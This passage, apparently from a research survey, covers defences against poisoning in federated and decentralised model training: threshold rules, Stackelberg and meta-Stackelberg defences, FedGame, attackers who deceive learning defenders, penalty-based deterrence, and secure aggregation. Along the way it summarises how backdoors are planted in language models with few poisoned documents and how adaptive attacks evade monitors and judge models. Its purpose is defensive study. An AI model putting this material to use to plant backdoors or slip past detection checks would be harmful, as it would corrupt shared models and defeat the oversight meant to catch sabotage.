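High fixed thresholds led to quick progress that later levelled off, while low ones started slowly but eventually did better. VISTA had the best overall results on every task. It was not very sensitive to the constant c, and in the one-parameter task values from 0.1 to 10 all worked well. A value of 0.01 made progress very slow because the threshold fell to 2 almost immediately and the server rejected most rounds.

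The experiments support adjusting the threshold during training, at least against attackers who behave as the model predicts. The researchers programmed the attackers to use the equilibrium errors, with no constant direction and no backdoor. For the neural networks, the researchers measured training loss, which a backdoor might barely change.

The attackers' weights on acceptance are also very low. At a weight of 0.00001, doubling the acceptance probability is worth as much to the attacker as a 0.0007% increase in squared error. The researchers chose the weights to give each task a clear trade-off between error and acceptance. With millions of parameters, random differences between reports largely average out, so a tiny reduction in the attacker's error can turn almost certain rejection into almost certain acceptance. An attacker who put a weight of 1 on acceptance would make that reduction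 even at a threshold of 2. The server could then probably use the strictest threshold from the start and would have little need for VISTA.

### Attackers who prefer training to halt

A competitor might only want the training run to fail. They can send an absurd report every round, which forces the server to discard the honest reports too. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because they can send something even more absurd. The limit on the error of accepted estimates still holds, but the server never accepts an estimate.

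Training can also stop when the attacker has only a mild preference for acceptance. In another example from Akbari Nodehi and colleagues, the attacker's payoff is

log(MSE) + 0.25 × log(PA + 0.3)

This payoff still rises with PA, so the theorem applies. But because of the added 0.3, the attacker loses little when PA falls to zero. With a server payoff of PA − MSE, the server's best threshold is 2. The attacker responds with errors so large that the acceptance probability at equilibrium is zero, so the server gets no answers.

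Withholding pay doesn't deter this attacker, and it drives honest participants away because they go unpaid too. If the calculation is reproducible, the server could repeat it whenever reports disagree, then ban the culprit or take their deposit. One recomputation per dispute would be practical if disputes were rare, but an attacker who can cheaply return under new names could start a dispute every round.

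## Defending against attackers whose aims are unknown

As the Stackelberg leader, the server has to predict how an attacker will respond to its rule, but it seldom knows what the attacker wants. A rule that works against one kind of attacker can fail against another.

Suppose the server can inspect one of two participants, A and B, in each round. Inspections always detect poison, and an attacker who is caught incurs a penalty of 40. A saboteur would gain 60 by poisoning A's update or 10 by poisoning B's. A fraudster who wants a backdoor would gain 10 through A or 60 through B. Each successful attack costs the server as much as the attacker gains. To deter an attack worth 60, the server must inspect the targeted participant with probability above 0.6.

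| Coverage of A and B | Expected damage from saboteur | Expected damage from fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 0.6, just under 0.4 | 0 | 36 |
| 0.5 each | 30 | 30 |
| Just under 0.4, just over 0.6 | 36 | 0 |

Splitting the inspections evenly deters neither attacker. If the server assigns the two equal probability, it does better to deter one and accept the damage from the other, which averages 18 across the two cases. This is the Bayesian approach, in which the server picks the rule that does best on average given its beliefs about the attacker. A server that minimizes worst-case damage would instead choose the even split, because damage then never exceeds 30.

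The server could also adapt. If it catches an attack through B, it is probably facing the fraudster and can move coverage to B.

### A game with hidden attacker types

Pan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*, and Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, develop a defence for federated learning that adapts in this way. They model training as a Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the players' latest moves. The game has five parts:

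- The state is the current shared model.
- Both players observe the model, but only the attacker knows which participants are malicious. A single attacker controls all of them.
- The attacker's type covers their aim (general damage, a backdoor or both), their method, and details such as the trigger and the number of malicious participants. The server has only a probability for each type.
- In each round, the server chooses how to filter and combine updates, and how it would clean up the resulting model before anyone uses it. The attacker chooses the malicious participants' updates.
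- The server's reward is higher when the cleaned-up model has a lower loss. The attacker's reward is higher when the model does badly or the backdoor works.

The game has no fines, deposits or lost pay, and attacking costs nothing. The defence can therefore limit the damage from an attack but does not deter anyone from attempting one.

In the ordinary Bayesian solution, the server picks the policy θ that maximises

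average over types of J(θ, that type's best attack on θ)

where J is the server's total reward over the run. This policy stays the same throughout training, even though the attacker's moves reveal something about their type. Pan and colleagues instead propose a "meta-Stackelberg equilibrium", in which the server maximises

average over types of J(θ′, that type's best attack on θ′), with θ′ = θ + ηg

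Here g is the direction of improvement that the server estimates from the rounds it has observed, and η is the size of the adjustment. The server needs a starting policy that it can quickly turn into a good defence against whichever attacker appears. It assumes that the attacker will respond to the adjusted policy.

### Practising against simulated attackers

The server finds its starting policy before the real training begins, by repeating four steps in a simulation:

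1. Draw several attacker types at random.
2. For each type, run some simulated training and adjust the policy to do better against that attacker.
3. Let the simulated attacker practise against the adjusted policy until its attack is close to a best response.
4. Use the results to improve the starting policy.

The server has no access to participants' data, so it needs substitute data. Li and colleagues gave it 100 real images for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used generative models to produce more. When the type of attack is unknown, the server trains its defence against attackers that were themselves trained by reinforcement learning. Their attacks are among the strongest known, so a defence that withstands them should also withstand weaker attacks with similar aims.

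During the real run, the server keeps adjusting its policy for a set number of rounds, such as 50 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. It has to estimate its reward from generated data. It can also reconstruct approximate versions of participants' data from their updates, then blur the results to protect privacy. This reconstruction is awkward in a system meant to keep data private, and *A Game-theoretic Framework for Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) lists the same technique, gradient inversion, among the attacks that federated learning has to guard against.

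### What the convergence result guarantees

Li and colleagues prove that their learning method reaches an approximate "first-order equilibrium" in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², with samples per iteration proportional to 1/ε⁴. The tolerance ε limits how quickly either player's payoff can rise when that player slightly changes their policy. Halving ε requires about four times as many iterations and 16 times as many samples in each.

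Every true equilibrium of this kind passes the first-order test, but so do other points, including some where a small change in a player's strategy gains almost nothing and a larger change could gain a lot. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a better policy for the server or a much better attack of a different kind.

The proof also assumes that the game is strictly competitive, meaning that any increase in the attacker's reward lowers the server's in a fixed proportion. This holds for an attacker who only wants to raise the model's loss, but not generally for backdoors, which can succeed without changing the loss on ordinary inputs. Another assumption rules out points where the attacker's learning could stall before reaching the best attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the literature offers no theoretical justification for this second assumption, though they cite experimental support.

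The equilibrium is for the simulated game. A further result limits how much worse the defence can do against an attack it was not trained against, but the limit weakens as the attack becomes less similar to the training attacks, so it offers little reassurance about a truly new one.

### Results against known and unfamiliar attacks

In each round of the experiments, the server drew 10% of the 100 participants. Ten participants were malicious in untargeted attacks and five in most backdoor attacks. The table gives the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and then the backdoor's success rate, both in per cent. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that resemble one the server computes on clean data, and NeuroClip limits the activity of neurons in the finished model.

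| Attack | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | FLTrust with NeuroClip | Adaptive defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 / 10.0 | 70.9 / 10.8 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 70.5 / 10.0 |
| Untargeted | 13.7 / 3.1 | 65.4 / 11.7 | 66.6 / 9.7 | 68.6 / 6.4 |
| Backdoor | 71.4 / 100 | 70.3 / 100 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 71.1 / 1.4 |
| Backdoor with split trigger | 70.1 / 78.2 | 69.0 / 77.4 | 66.2 / 99.5 | 67.0 / 28.4 |
| Untargeted and split trigger | 11.2 / 18.2 | 64.4 / 73.1 | 60.3 / 84.2 | 69.3 / 21.4 |

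The adaptive defence performed best against the combined attack; methods designed for one kind of attack tend to fail against the other. However, these figures are for a simpler version of the defence, which was trained only against attackers who never change their methods. It was also tested on attacks used in its training, alone or in combination. The results for FLTrust with NeuroClip are identical to four decimal places under no attack and under the ordinary backdoor, which suggests a copying error in one of the two rows.

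Li and colleagues tested the full Stackelberg version separately. It adapted quickly to attackers that used reinforcement learning, while the simpler version adapted slowly on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10. The full version also did well against an untargeted attack that it had not been trained against.

Unfamiliar backdoors were harder to defend against. When the server didn't know the trigger, the backdoor still worked almost half the time at the end of training. When the server knew the trigger but not the target class, the defence was unstable because it sometimes guarded against the wrong class. Reconstructing triggers and data during the run helped considerably. All these tests used small image classifiers, and Li and colleagues leave language models and large generative models to future work.

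### FedGame

*FedGame* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) focuses on backdoor attackers who adjust their methods from round to round. The server first averages all the updates into a trial model, which will probably contain any backdoor the attackers have planted. It then finds the small pattern that most easily pushes that model towards a single class, adds the pattern to clean images, and tests each participant's model on them. If a participant's model assigns 95% of these images to the suspected class, their update gets a weight of 0.05.

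The attacker knows about this test and chooses how much data to poison. Poisoning more data strengthens the backdoor but reduces the update's weight. The attacker can also redesign the trigger during training.

The experiments used ten participants, six malicious. Against one standard attack on CIFAR-10, FedGame cut the backdoor's success rate to between 9% and 12%, about the same as without an attack. The rate was at least 95% under all six rival defences. On MNIST, FedGame still worked when eight of the ten participants were malicious. However, it reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to about 75%, compared with 81% for plain averaging without an attack.

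Jia and colleagues prove that the attacked model stays within a limited distance of the model that training would have produced without an attack. The proof assumes that the attackers poison a limited amount of data and that the loss function is convex, which isn't true for neural networks. Even under these assumptions, one model can contain a backdoor when another with similar parameters doesn't.

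FedGame needs some clean images, though they can come from a different task. It also looks for one trigger and one target class at a time. Wehbi and colleagues describe backdoors in which the strength of a trigger determines the class, and others that work only when several triggers appear together. Like the meta-Stackelberg defence, FedGame imposes no penalty beyond reducing an update's influence.

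### Learning from accepted and rejected reports

In the game of coding, the server's best acceptance threshold depends on how much the attacker values acceptance. *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* studies a server that doesn't know this. The server can try different thresholds and count how often it accepts the reports, but it can't measure the error in its estimates because it doesn't know the true answers.

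The server doesn't need to know the attacker's payoffs, because the curve that links the acceptance probability to the largest possible error doesn't depend on them. In the earlier example with a threshold of 4, a server that accepts about 55% of rounds can read a mean squared error of about 4.7 off the curve and then calculate its own payoff.

The basic method tests evenly spaced thresholds many times each and keeps the one with the highest estimated payoff. With enough tests, the server's payoff is very likely to be within a chosen margin of the best possible. Halving the margin takes roughly eight times as many rounds, because the server has to test twice as many thresholds and run four times as many tests on each. A faster version drops thresholds as soon as they are clearly worse than the leading one.

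This guarantee covers only the final choice of threshold, but the server also loses when it tests bad ones, so *Learning from Acceptance* counts the losses from every round. Its method concentrates on thresholds that have done well or it has rarely tried, and explores new ones only where it is still uncertain. If payoffs change smoothly with the threshold, the average loss per round shrinks at least about as fast as one over the cube root of the number of rounds.

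In a simulation of 100,000 rounds, the older method used 45,920 rounds to test 14 thresholds. The newer method tested only 11 thresholds in the whole run and reduced the total loss by 37%.

Both methods would be hard to use in training. The VISTA experiments lasted at most 10,000 rounds, far fewer than the older method needed for its tests alone. The best threshold also changes as the gradient shrinks, but these methods look for a single one.

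### Attackers who mislead a learning server

Both methods assume the attacker cares only about the current round. But an attacker who knows the server is learning could accept a worse result now to get a more favourable rule later. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies followers who do this by consistently behaving as if they had someone else's payoffs.

In the game of coding, an attacker has a strong motive to misrepresent their preferences. An attacker with a weight of 5 on acceptance, who was almost harmless in the earlier example, has a payoff of only about −1.1. If they act as though their weight were 0.75, the server learns to use a threshold of 6.75. The attacker's true payoff rises to about 1.2, and the server's falls from 24.7 to 10.1. If the server then stops learning, the attacker can stop pretending and choose an error that always passes, which raises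 their payoff to about 2.1.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) analyses this problem in security games. In one example, a single guard protects two targets that are equally important to the defender, who loses 1 if an attack succeeds. The attacker would gain 3 from target A and 1 from target B. If the defender knows these payoffs, it guards A three-quarters of the time, and the attacker's expected payoff is 0.75. If the attacker acts as though both targets were worth 1, the defender learns to guard them equally. The attacker then attacks A for an expected payoff of 1.5, and the defender's expected loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. The defender cannot detect the deception, because an attacker who really valued the targets equally might also attack A.

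Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker can always get its best possible outcome by leading the defender to a maximin strategy, which is the best strategy against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have calculated that strategy without learning anything about the attacker.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to Stackelberg games in general. It shows that a follower can efficiently calculate which false payoffs to act on, and can achieve the best result that any such deception allows or come arbitrarily close to it. The leader's one protection is that, if it learns correctly from the false responses, the outcome it learns gives it at least its maximin payoff, which is the most it can guarantee whatever the follower does.

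A server that learned its inspection rate by experiment would face the same problem. Suppose the penalty is 340 and the server gradually inspects less until attacks appear. An attacker with an outside benefit of 50 could attack profitably once the rate fell below 0.160, but could instead imitate an attacker whose benefit is only 10 by staying honest until the rate reached about 0.036. Attacking would then yield an expected payoff of about 47, compared with about 8 for honest work.

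### Limiting the gains from deception

Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender announce in advance how it will use what it learns. In their example, whenever the defender learns that the attacker values the targets equally, it could guard B slightly less often than A, say 49% of the time instead of 50%. An attacker who really valued them equally would then always attack B, so one who is pretending to must do the same. The pretender gets about 0.5, less than the 0.75 they would get by being truthful. Gan and colleagues give an efficient method for computing the best such policy from a known list of attacker types, and a simpler rule for when there is no list. Both significantly improved the defender's results in randomly generated games.

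This remedy assumes that the attacker never drops its pretence. Gan and colleagues set aside the possibility that it might because the defender would notice the change, but in training a short attack could succeed before the server noticed.

The defender can also make a robust commitment, which prepares for the worst of a range of plausible payoffs without learning from the attacker. The attacker can't manipulate this commitment, but it is usually weaker than a rule based on accurate information. In the earlier inspection example, preparing for attacks worth up to twice the estimate costs only about 0.10 more per update. Zhang and colleagues take a similar approach to attacks on privacy, giving the players upper and lower bounds on payoffs instead of exact values.

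If the server does want to learn, it can make deception less profitable by reacting slowly. Suppose it inspects 10% of updates and an attacker plans to attack once. Attacking now would earn them about 19 more than honest work, while waiting for the inspection rate to fall to 3.6% would raise that gain to about 39. If they value a payoff one round later at 98% of its present value, waiting is worthwhile only if the rate falls within about 36 rounds. If the server takes longer than that to reduce inspections, the attacker does better by attacking at once, which reveals their true aims.

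But the server learns only from the attacks it catches. If it inspected 10% of updates and detected 80% of the poisoned ones it inspected, it would miss 92% of attacks and lose 100 on each. Learning by experiment therefore suits small, frequent errors better than backdoors, for which a robust commitment is usually safer.

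## Attacks that penalties do not deter

Even a robust commitment requires the server to put an upper limit on what an attack is worth, and to have a real chance of catching the culprit and making them pay. Ignoring pay and costs, the deterrence condition reduces to

P > B(1 − s)/s

where P is the penalty, B the outside benefit and s the chance of being caught. No rule can satisfy this if B is too large for any penalty the server could collect, or if s is close to zero. The formula also assumes that the attacker is the one who pays P, which isn't always true.

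### Gains from outside the training run

The server sets the pay and the deposits, so it knows what they are worth, but it has no control over B. A competitor might gain from ruining a training run, and a state might want a backdoor in a model that a foreign government uses. Both cases are hypothetical, but researchers have analysed similar motives in blockchains, which also rely on deposits and let anyone join.

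*Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* argues that an attacker can create their own motive by betting against the network. Suppose a training project pays participants in tokens that trade on an exchange. An attacker borrows tokens worth 100,000, sells them and sabotages the run. If the price falls by 10%, the attacker buys the tokens back for 90,000, returns them and keeps 10,000. If the chance of being caught is 16%, the penalty must exceed 52,500 to deter this attack. An attacker who doubles the bet doubles the penalty needed, so no fixed deposit is large enough to deter every attack. The attack doesn't have to work every time, because the bet is profitable on average as long as the run is more likely to fail than traders expect.

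The argument is an informal sketch, and it assumes a market where others will take the opposite side of a large bet. A project without a token, or with one that hardly trades, is safer from this kind of attack. That protection weakens as the project grows and its token becomes easier to bet against.

Undoing the damage may not remove the outside benefit either. *Privacy is Fungibility* (2026) adds a term for outside benefits to a standard formula for the cost of attacking a blockchain, with a competitor as one example of an attacker who might receive them. If the network reverses the attack, the attacker loses whatever they took from inside the network but may keep the outside benefit. Similarly, a competitor who sabotages a training run still gains a week if the server detects the sabotage and restores last week's model. Even without outside benefits, a network's own rules may be too weak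 to deter attacks. *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* (2023) concludes that, except in the special case of a purely external attacker, someone who controls most of a blockchain can attack it at a negative cost if those rules are the only defense. The network's security must therefore depend on something outside its rules.

At least one documented attack earned less of the target network's own rewards than honest participation would have. Monero is a cryptocurrency whose miners compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared ledger and earn a reward for each accepted block. In August 2025 another network, Qubic, began holding back blocks and releasing them strategically, which can make other miners waste their work. Qubic advertised this as a "51% takeover", but Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, estimate that it averaged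 about 23% of the mining power and never held a majority for a whole day. It earned 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than the 11,505 they would expect from honest mining.

A model that counted only mining rewards would not have predicted this campaign. Qubic may have wanted publicity, or to support its own token, which it said it was buying back with the proceeds. But the token lost 43% of its value between the start of August and mid-October, while Monero's price fell 1%. Some of the mining loss may have come from poor coordination, since Qubic's miners sometimes competed with each other for the same place in the ledger. The case is good evidence that a well-funded outsider will sometimes attack at a loss, but it does not show why.

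Some people would poison a model for no financial gain. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a campaign that tries to get AI companies to collect poisoned training data from the web. Its supporters object to AI itself, and they have no pay or deposit to lose. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers a hypothetical attacker who poisons advanced AI systems to make them secretly loyal and then uses them to seize power. Losing a deposit would not deter such an attacker.

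### A low chance of being caught

*Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang et al., 2026) found that a single malicious participant could undermine a shared language model's safety training with an 80% success rate, while the server's defences detected the attack only 7% of the time.

Using 7% as the value of s is only an illustration. It describes how particular defences did against an attack built to evade them, and a real server might do better or worse. But it gives a sense of how quickly the required penalty grows:

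| Chance of being caught | Minimum penalty as a multiple of B | Minimum penalty if B = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50 |
| 16% | 5.25 | 263 |
| 7% | 13.3 | 664 |
| 0.7% | 142 | 7,093 |

In the last row, the server inspects a tenth of updates and detects 7% of the poisoned ones it inspects. To deter an attack worth $1 million, an attacker who is caught would have to lose $142 million.

Deposits could rarely be that large, but even if they could, honest participants would have a problem. With the penalty at its minimum, an honest participant's expected loss from false alarms, apart from lost pay, is

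(a/d) × B(1 − s)

where a is the false alarm rate and d the detection rate. With the earlier detection rate of 80%, a false alarm rate of 2% and one update in five inspected, this is about 1. With a detection rate of 7%, it is 13.3 if the server inspects everything and 14.2 if it inspects a tenth, and honest work earns only 8. Changing the inspection rate barely helps, because fewer inspections require larger fines. What matters is the ratio a/d. A server whose test is only a few times more likely to condemn a poisoned update than an honest one can't fix that with penalties.

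Detection may also get harder as models grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If all documents are about the same length, an inspector who reads 10,000 chosen at random and recognises poison on sight has a 30% chance of finding any in the smallest model's dataset and a 1.6% chance in the largest's.

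These models were trained in one place, so the experiments did not test how well a server could spot poisoned updates. The results matter here because participants supply data as well as computation, and a participant's share of the data could easily include a few hundred bad documents. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text weakened a backdoor, but slowly. Kim, Choo and colleagues cite evidence that poison from the first phase of training can survive extensive safety training later. SENTINEL tended to miss weak attacks that did little harm, but a rarely used backdoor might be just as hard to detect and do a great deal of harm.

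### Penalties that fall on someone else

Suppose an attacker breaks into an honest participant's computer and sends a poisoned update in their name. If the server catches it, the participant loses the deposit and the attacker loses nothing. The attacker's expected payoff is then

(1 − s)B − K

where K is the cost of breaking in. With B = 50 and s = 0.16, the attack is worthwhile whenever the break-in costs less than 42, and the size of the deposit makes no difference. The server can still reduce the attacker's payoff by catching and discarding more poisoned updates. If s were 0.9, any break-in that cost more than 5 would be unprofitable.

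Deposits are still of some use here because they give participants a reason to secure their computers, but nobody can do that perfectly. If a participant with a deposit of 1,000 had a 5% chance of being hijacked during the run and the server caught 16% of hijackers, the participant would lose an average of 8, the same as the profit from one round. A higher detection rate would protect the model better but cost this participant more. The server could refund participants who showed that they had been hijacked, but this would give poisoners a reason to fake break-ins.

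An attacker may be able to poison a training run without breaking into anything. Many participants fine-tune language models on third-party or public data, and they can unknowingly pass on poison planted in it. The attacker never joined the run and has no deposit to lose.

The server can also blame the wrong worker. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (2026) studies networks in which different people's computers each run part of a trained language model, and finds that the network may detect a corrupted result but attribute it to an innocent worker. The paper covers inference, but a training run split between machines faces a similar problem.

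*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) calls an attack on a blockchain "expensive due to collapse" if the attacker loses money only because the whole network does, for example when its token crashes. An attack is "expensive in the absence of collapse" if the network punishes the attacker without harming honest participants. Deposits can guarantee this second outcome for attacks that make the ledger contradict itself, but only if honest participants stay active and messages arrive on time. No such guarantee is possible if participants come and go or the network is unreliable for long periods.

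Even these results are for cheating that leaves clear evidence, such as two contradictory messages with the same digital signature, whereas a poisoned update usually leaves only a statistical suspicion. Evidence is also not enough if the network can't act on it. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) describes how rational participants could coordinate an attack on a blockchain without losing their deposits. It argues that claims of security should rest on analysis of incentives and enforcement, not on the amount nominally at risk, and that outside authority may be the only effective recourse after such an attack.

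### Robust aggregation as a second layer

Robust aggregation rules, such as the trimmed mean and Krum, work even if the attacker has nothing to lose. They make a poisoned update less effective, which lowers the attacker's benefit B, without identifying anyone. If the rule removed 90% of that benefit, the minimum penalty at a 7% chance of being caught would fall from 664 to 66. The two defences complement each other because aggregation limits the damage from attackers who don't care about penalties, while penalties discourage rational participants from submitting poisoned updates repeatedly until one gets through.

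The reduction in B from aggregation is much less certain against a capable attacker. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) reports that an adaptive attack defeated all nine robust aggregation methods it was tried against. Robust rules also need an honest majority, and the experiments with rare digits showed that these rules can discard honest participants with unusual data.

Adding checks helps only if they fail in different cases. Two checks that each miss half of all poisoned updates would together miss a quarter if their mistakes were independent. But if both look for large changes to the model, an attacker who keeps the changes small gets past both. Tang and colleagues considered one check on the model's performance and another on its answers. Both worked well against simple attacks, but the 7% detection rate is for an attack designed to evade both. A server should measure how well its defences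 work together against an attacker who knows about all of them, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

### Checking the content of contributions

Nobody can tell by reading an update what the participant wants the model to learn, but in some kinds of training participants share text. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies decentralised reinforcement learning, in which participants have their models answer questions, exchange the answers and train on those that score well. An automatic check gives an answer full marks if the final result is correct and in the right format, even if the answer also contains something harmful.

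In most of the experiments, one of four participants was malicious. Training on poisoned answers made the honest participants' models insert an irrelevant phrase, make false calculations, add potentially malicious code to programs or write needlessly long answers. Some attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time within 50 training steps.

Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. The first checks whether each word, or part of a word, is among the 50 the shared model ranks as most likely at that point. It stopped the phrase and the malicious code. It missed the false calculations, probably because the model sometimes gives a wrong number a fairly high probability, and it missed the long answers because the shared model had generated them. The check takes little compute but works only if all participants have the same model.

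The second defence uses another language model to judge each answer, and gives a score of zero to any it classifies as malicious. This also stopped the phrase and the malicious code. The false calculations spread for about 50 steps before the honest models unlearned them. The long answers again evaded the defence, because there is no reliable way to tell a malicious long answer from an honest one. A limit on length would help, but it has to suit the task.

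The judge's own error rates varied a lot with its size and with whether it reasoned step by step before giving a verdict:

| Judge | Honest answers rejected | False calculations caught | Irrelevant phrase caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, with reasoning | 16.8% | 92.6% | 62% |
| 14 billion, with reasoning | 25.3% | 98.5% | 96.3% |
| 14 billion, verdict only | 5% | 80.6% | 14% |
| 32 billion, with reasoning | 4% | 98.8% | 63% |

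Blagoev and colleagues used the 14-billion-parameter judge with reasoning, which is the best filter in the table but may not be the best basis for penalties. Suppose the server checks every answer and faces the phrase attack with the earlier values (B = 50, R = 10, C = 2). With the 14-billion judge, a fine of 0.3 is enough to make the attack's expected payoff negative, and honest participants earn about 5.4 per answer. With the 32-billion judge, the fine has to be about 32, but honest participants earn 6.3 because the judge rarely flags their answers. The larger judge therefore leaves honest participants better off when attackers are rational, but it would let through 37% of the poison from attackers who ignore fines.

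Random spot checks would be a mistake with the 14-billion-parameter judge. If the server checked one answer in ten, the fine would have to exceed 543, and honest participants would lose about 6 per answer.

None of the attackers in the experiments adapted to the defences, and Blagoev and colleagues warn that some might find wording that tricks the judge. Nobody was paid or fined, so the experiments tested detection but not deterrence. The researchers also tried letting participants judge answers with the models they were training, which worked poorly. They add that a participant who wants to maximise rewards should accept every answer, a problem close to the verifier's dilemma.

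Content checks restore the detection rate d, but they require someone to read the contributions. That is a minor drawback when the questions are public maths problems, but it would be unacceptable for hospital records.

### Known participants and lawsuits

If the server knows who a culprit is, a court can order them to pay much more than their deposit. *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* accepts that its argument about betting need not apply to a closed group whose members are identified and have signed contracts, because the threat of very large damages may keep them honest. Vetting can also keep out people with an obvious motive to attack, such as competitors, and makes it harder for someone to return under another name after a ban.

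In 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, sued a former intern in China for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's allegation that he tampered with the code of a model training project because he was unhappy about how it allocated resources. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) calls both the size of the claim and the decision to sue an intern unusual.

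If a court awarded the full $1.1 million and the culprit could pay it, the threat would deter attacks worth up to about $83,000 at a 7% chance of being caught, and up to about $7,800 at 0.7%. Legal liability therefore raises P well above most deposits but doesn't make up for very poor detection. Many people could never pay that much, so the real penalty is smaller. The allegation against the intern also illustrates a limit of vetting, since the company had chosen him and knew who he was. If the allegation is true, his motive was a grievance that probably arose after he joined.

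Lawsuits are slow, and they are a weak threat against a foreign state or someone in a country that won't cooperate. If an attacker hijacks a participant, the server's operator would accuse that participant first, although a court may be better than a smart contract at working out who was responsible.

Checking identities and signing contracts would make a project less open. Covenant-72B drew on at least 70 participants without requiring approval to join, and a project with these requirements would lose some of them. It would also exclude people who have legitimate reasons to contribute anonymously. The requirements would add little work for a consortium of ten hospitals, which already know each other and have lawyers.

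### Inspecting updates and hiding them

Almost every inspection in the earlier sections requires someone to see the individual updates. Participants have good reasons to object, because individual updates can leak private data and the server receives them directly. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) shows that a single participant can recover other participants' private training sentences word for word, even from combined updates.

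The usual protection is secure aggregation, which *CQSA* (2026) defines as a protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the updates while each one stays hidden. One common method uses random numbers that cancel out. Suppose an honest participant's update is 1, an attacker's is −59, and the two share a secret random number, 500. The honest participant adds 500 and sends 501, and the attacker subtracts 500 and sends −559. The server adds the two messages and gets −58, the correct total, while both updates stay hidden. In a real system, every participant shares secret numbers with several others.

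The server can see that −58 is suspicious, but not who caused it. It can't fine the culprit or apply the trimmed mean to individual updates. It could discard the whole round, but that would remove everyone's honest work along with the attacker's benefit. Secure aggregation effectively sets d to zero for penalties that depend on inspecting updates. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) describes the same conflict between privacy, which requires hiding information about individual participants, and security, which requires the server to compare their contributions.

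Several methods try to filter out poisoned updates while keeping all updates private. *FORTA* (2025) describes systems that use cryptography to calculate the distances between hidden updates, then exclude those far from the rest. The server never sees the updates, although in some versions it learns the distances, which is a small loss of privacy. Distances are enough for rules such as Krum, but they don't reveal what an update would do to the model, so a backdoor in an otherwise ordinary update would pass the filter.

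*PRoVeFL* (2026) notes that combinations of secure aggregation and robust rules often need a lot of computation and communication, or require participants to trust a party they would rather not trust. It also points out that if nobody can see the updates, a dishonest server could report a false total or penalise the wrong people. The server should therefore have to prove that it combined the updates correctly. This adds overhead but makes the server's commitment to the announced rule more credible.

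A compromise that needs less computation is to hide updates only within small groups. With groups of five, the server can test each group's total and reject the bad ones. Fining all five members of a rejected group may punish four innocent people, but rejecting the total without fining anyone does not deter attackers. The server could ask the members of a suspicious group to reveal their updates to a trusted inspector, which would limit the loss of privacy to a few people per round. However, an attacker could then poison updates to expose the other members of their group. Projects that train only on public data avoid this trade-off, because participants have little to hide and anyone can recompute their work.
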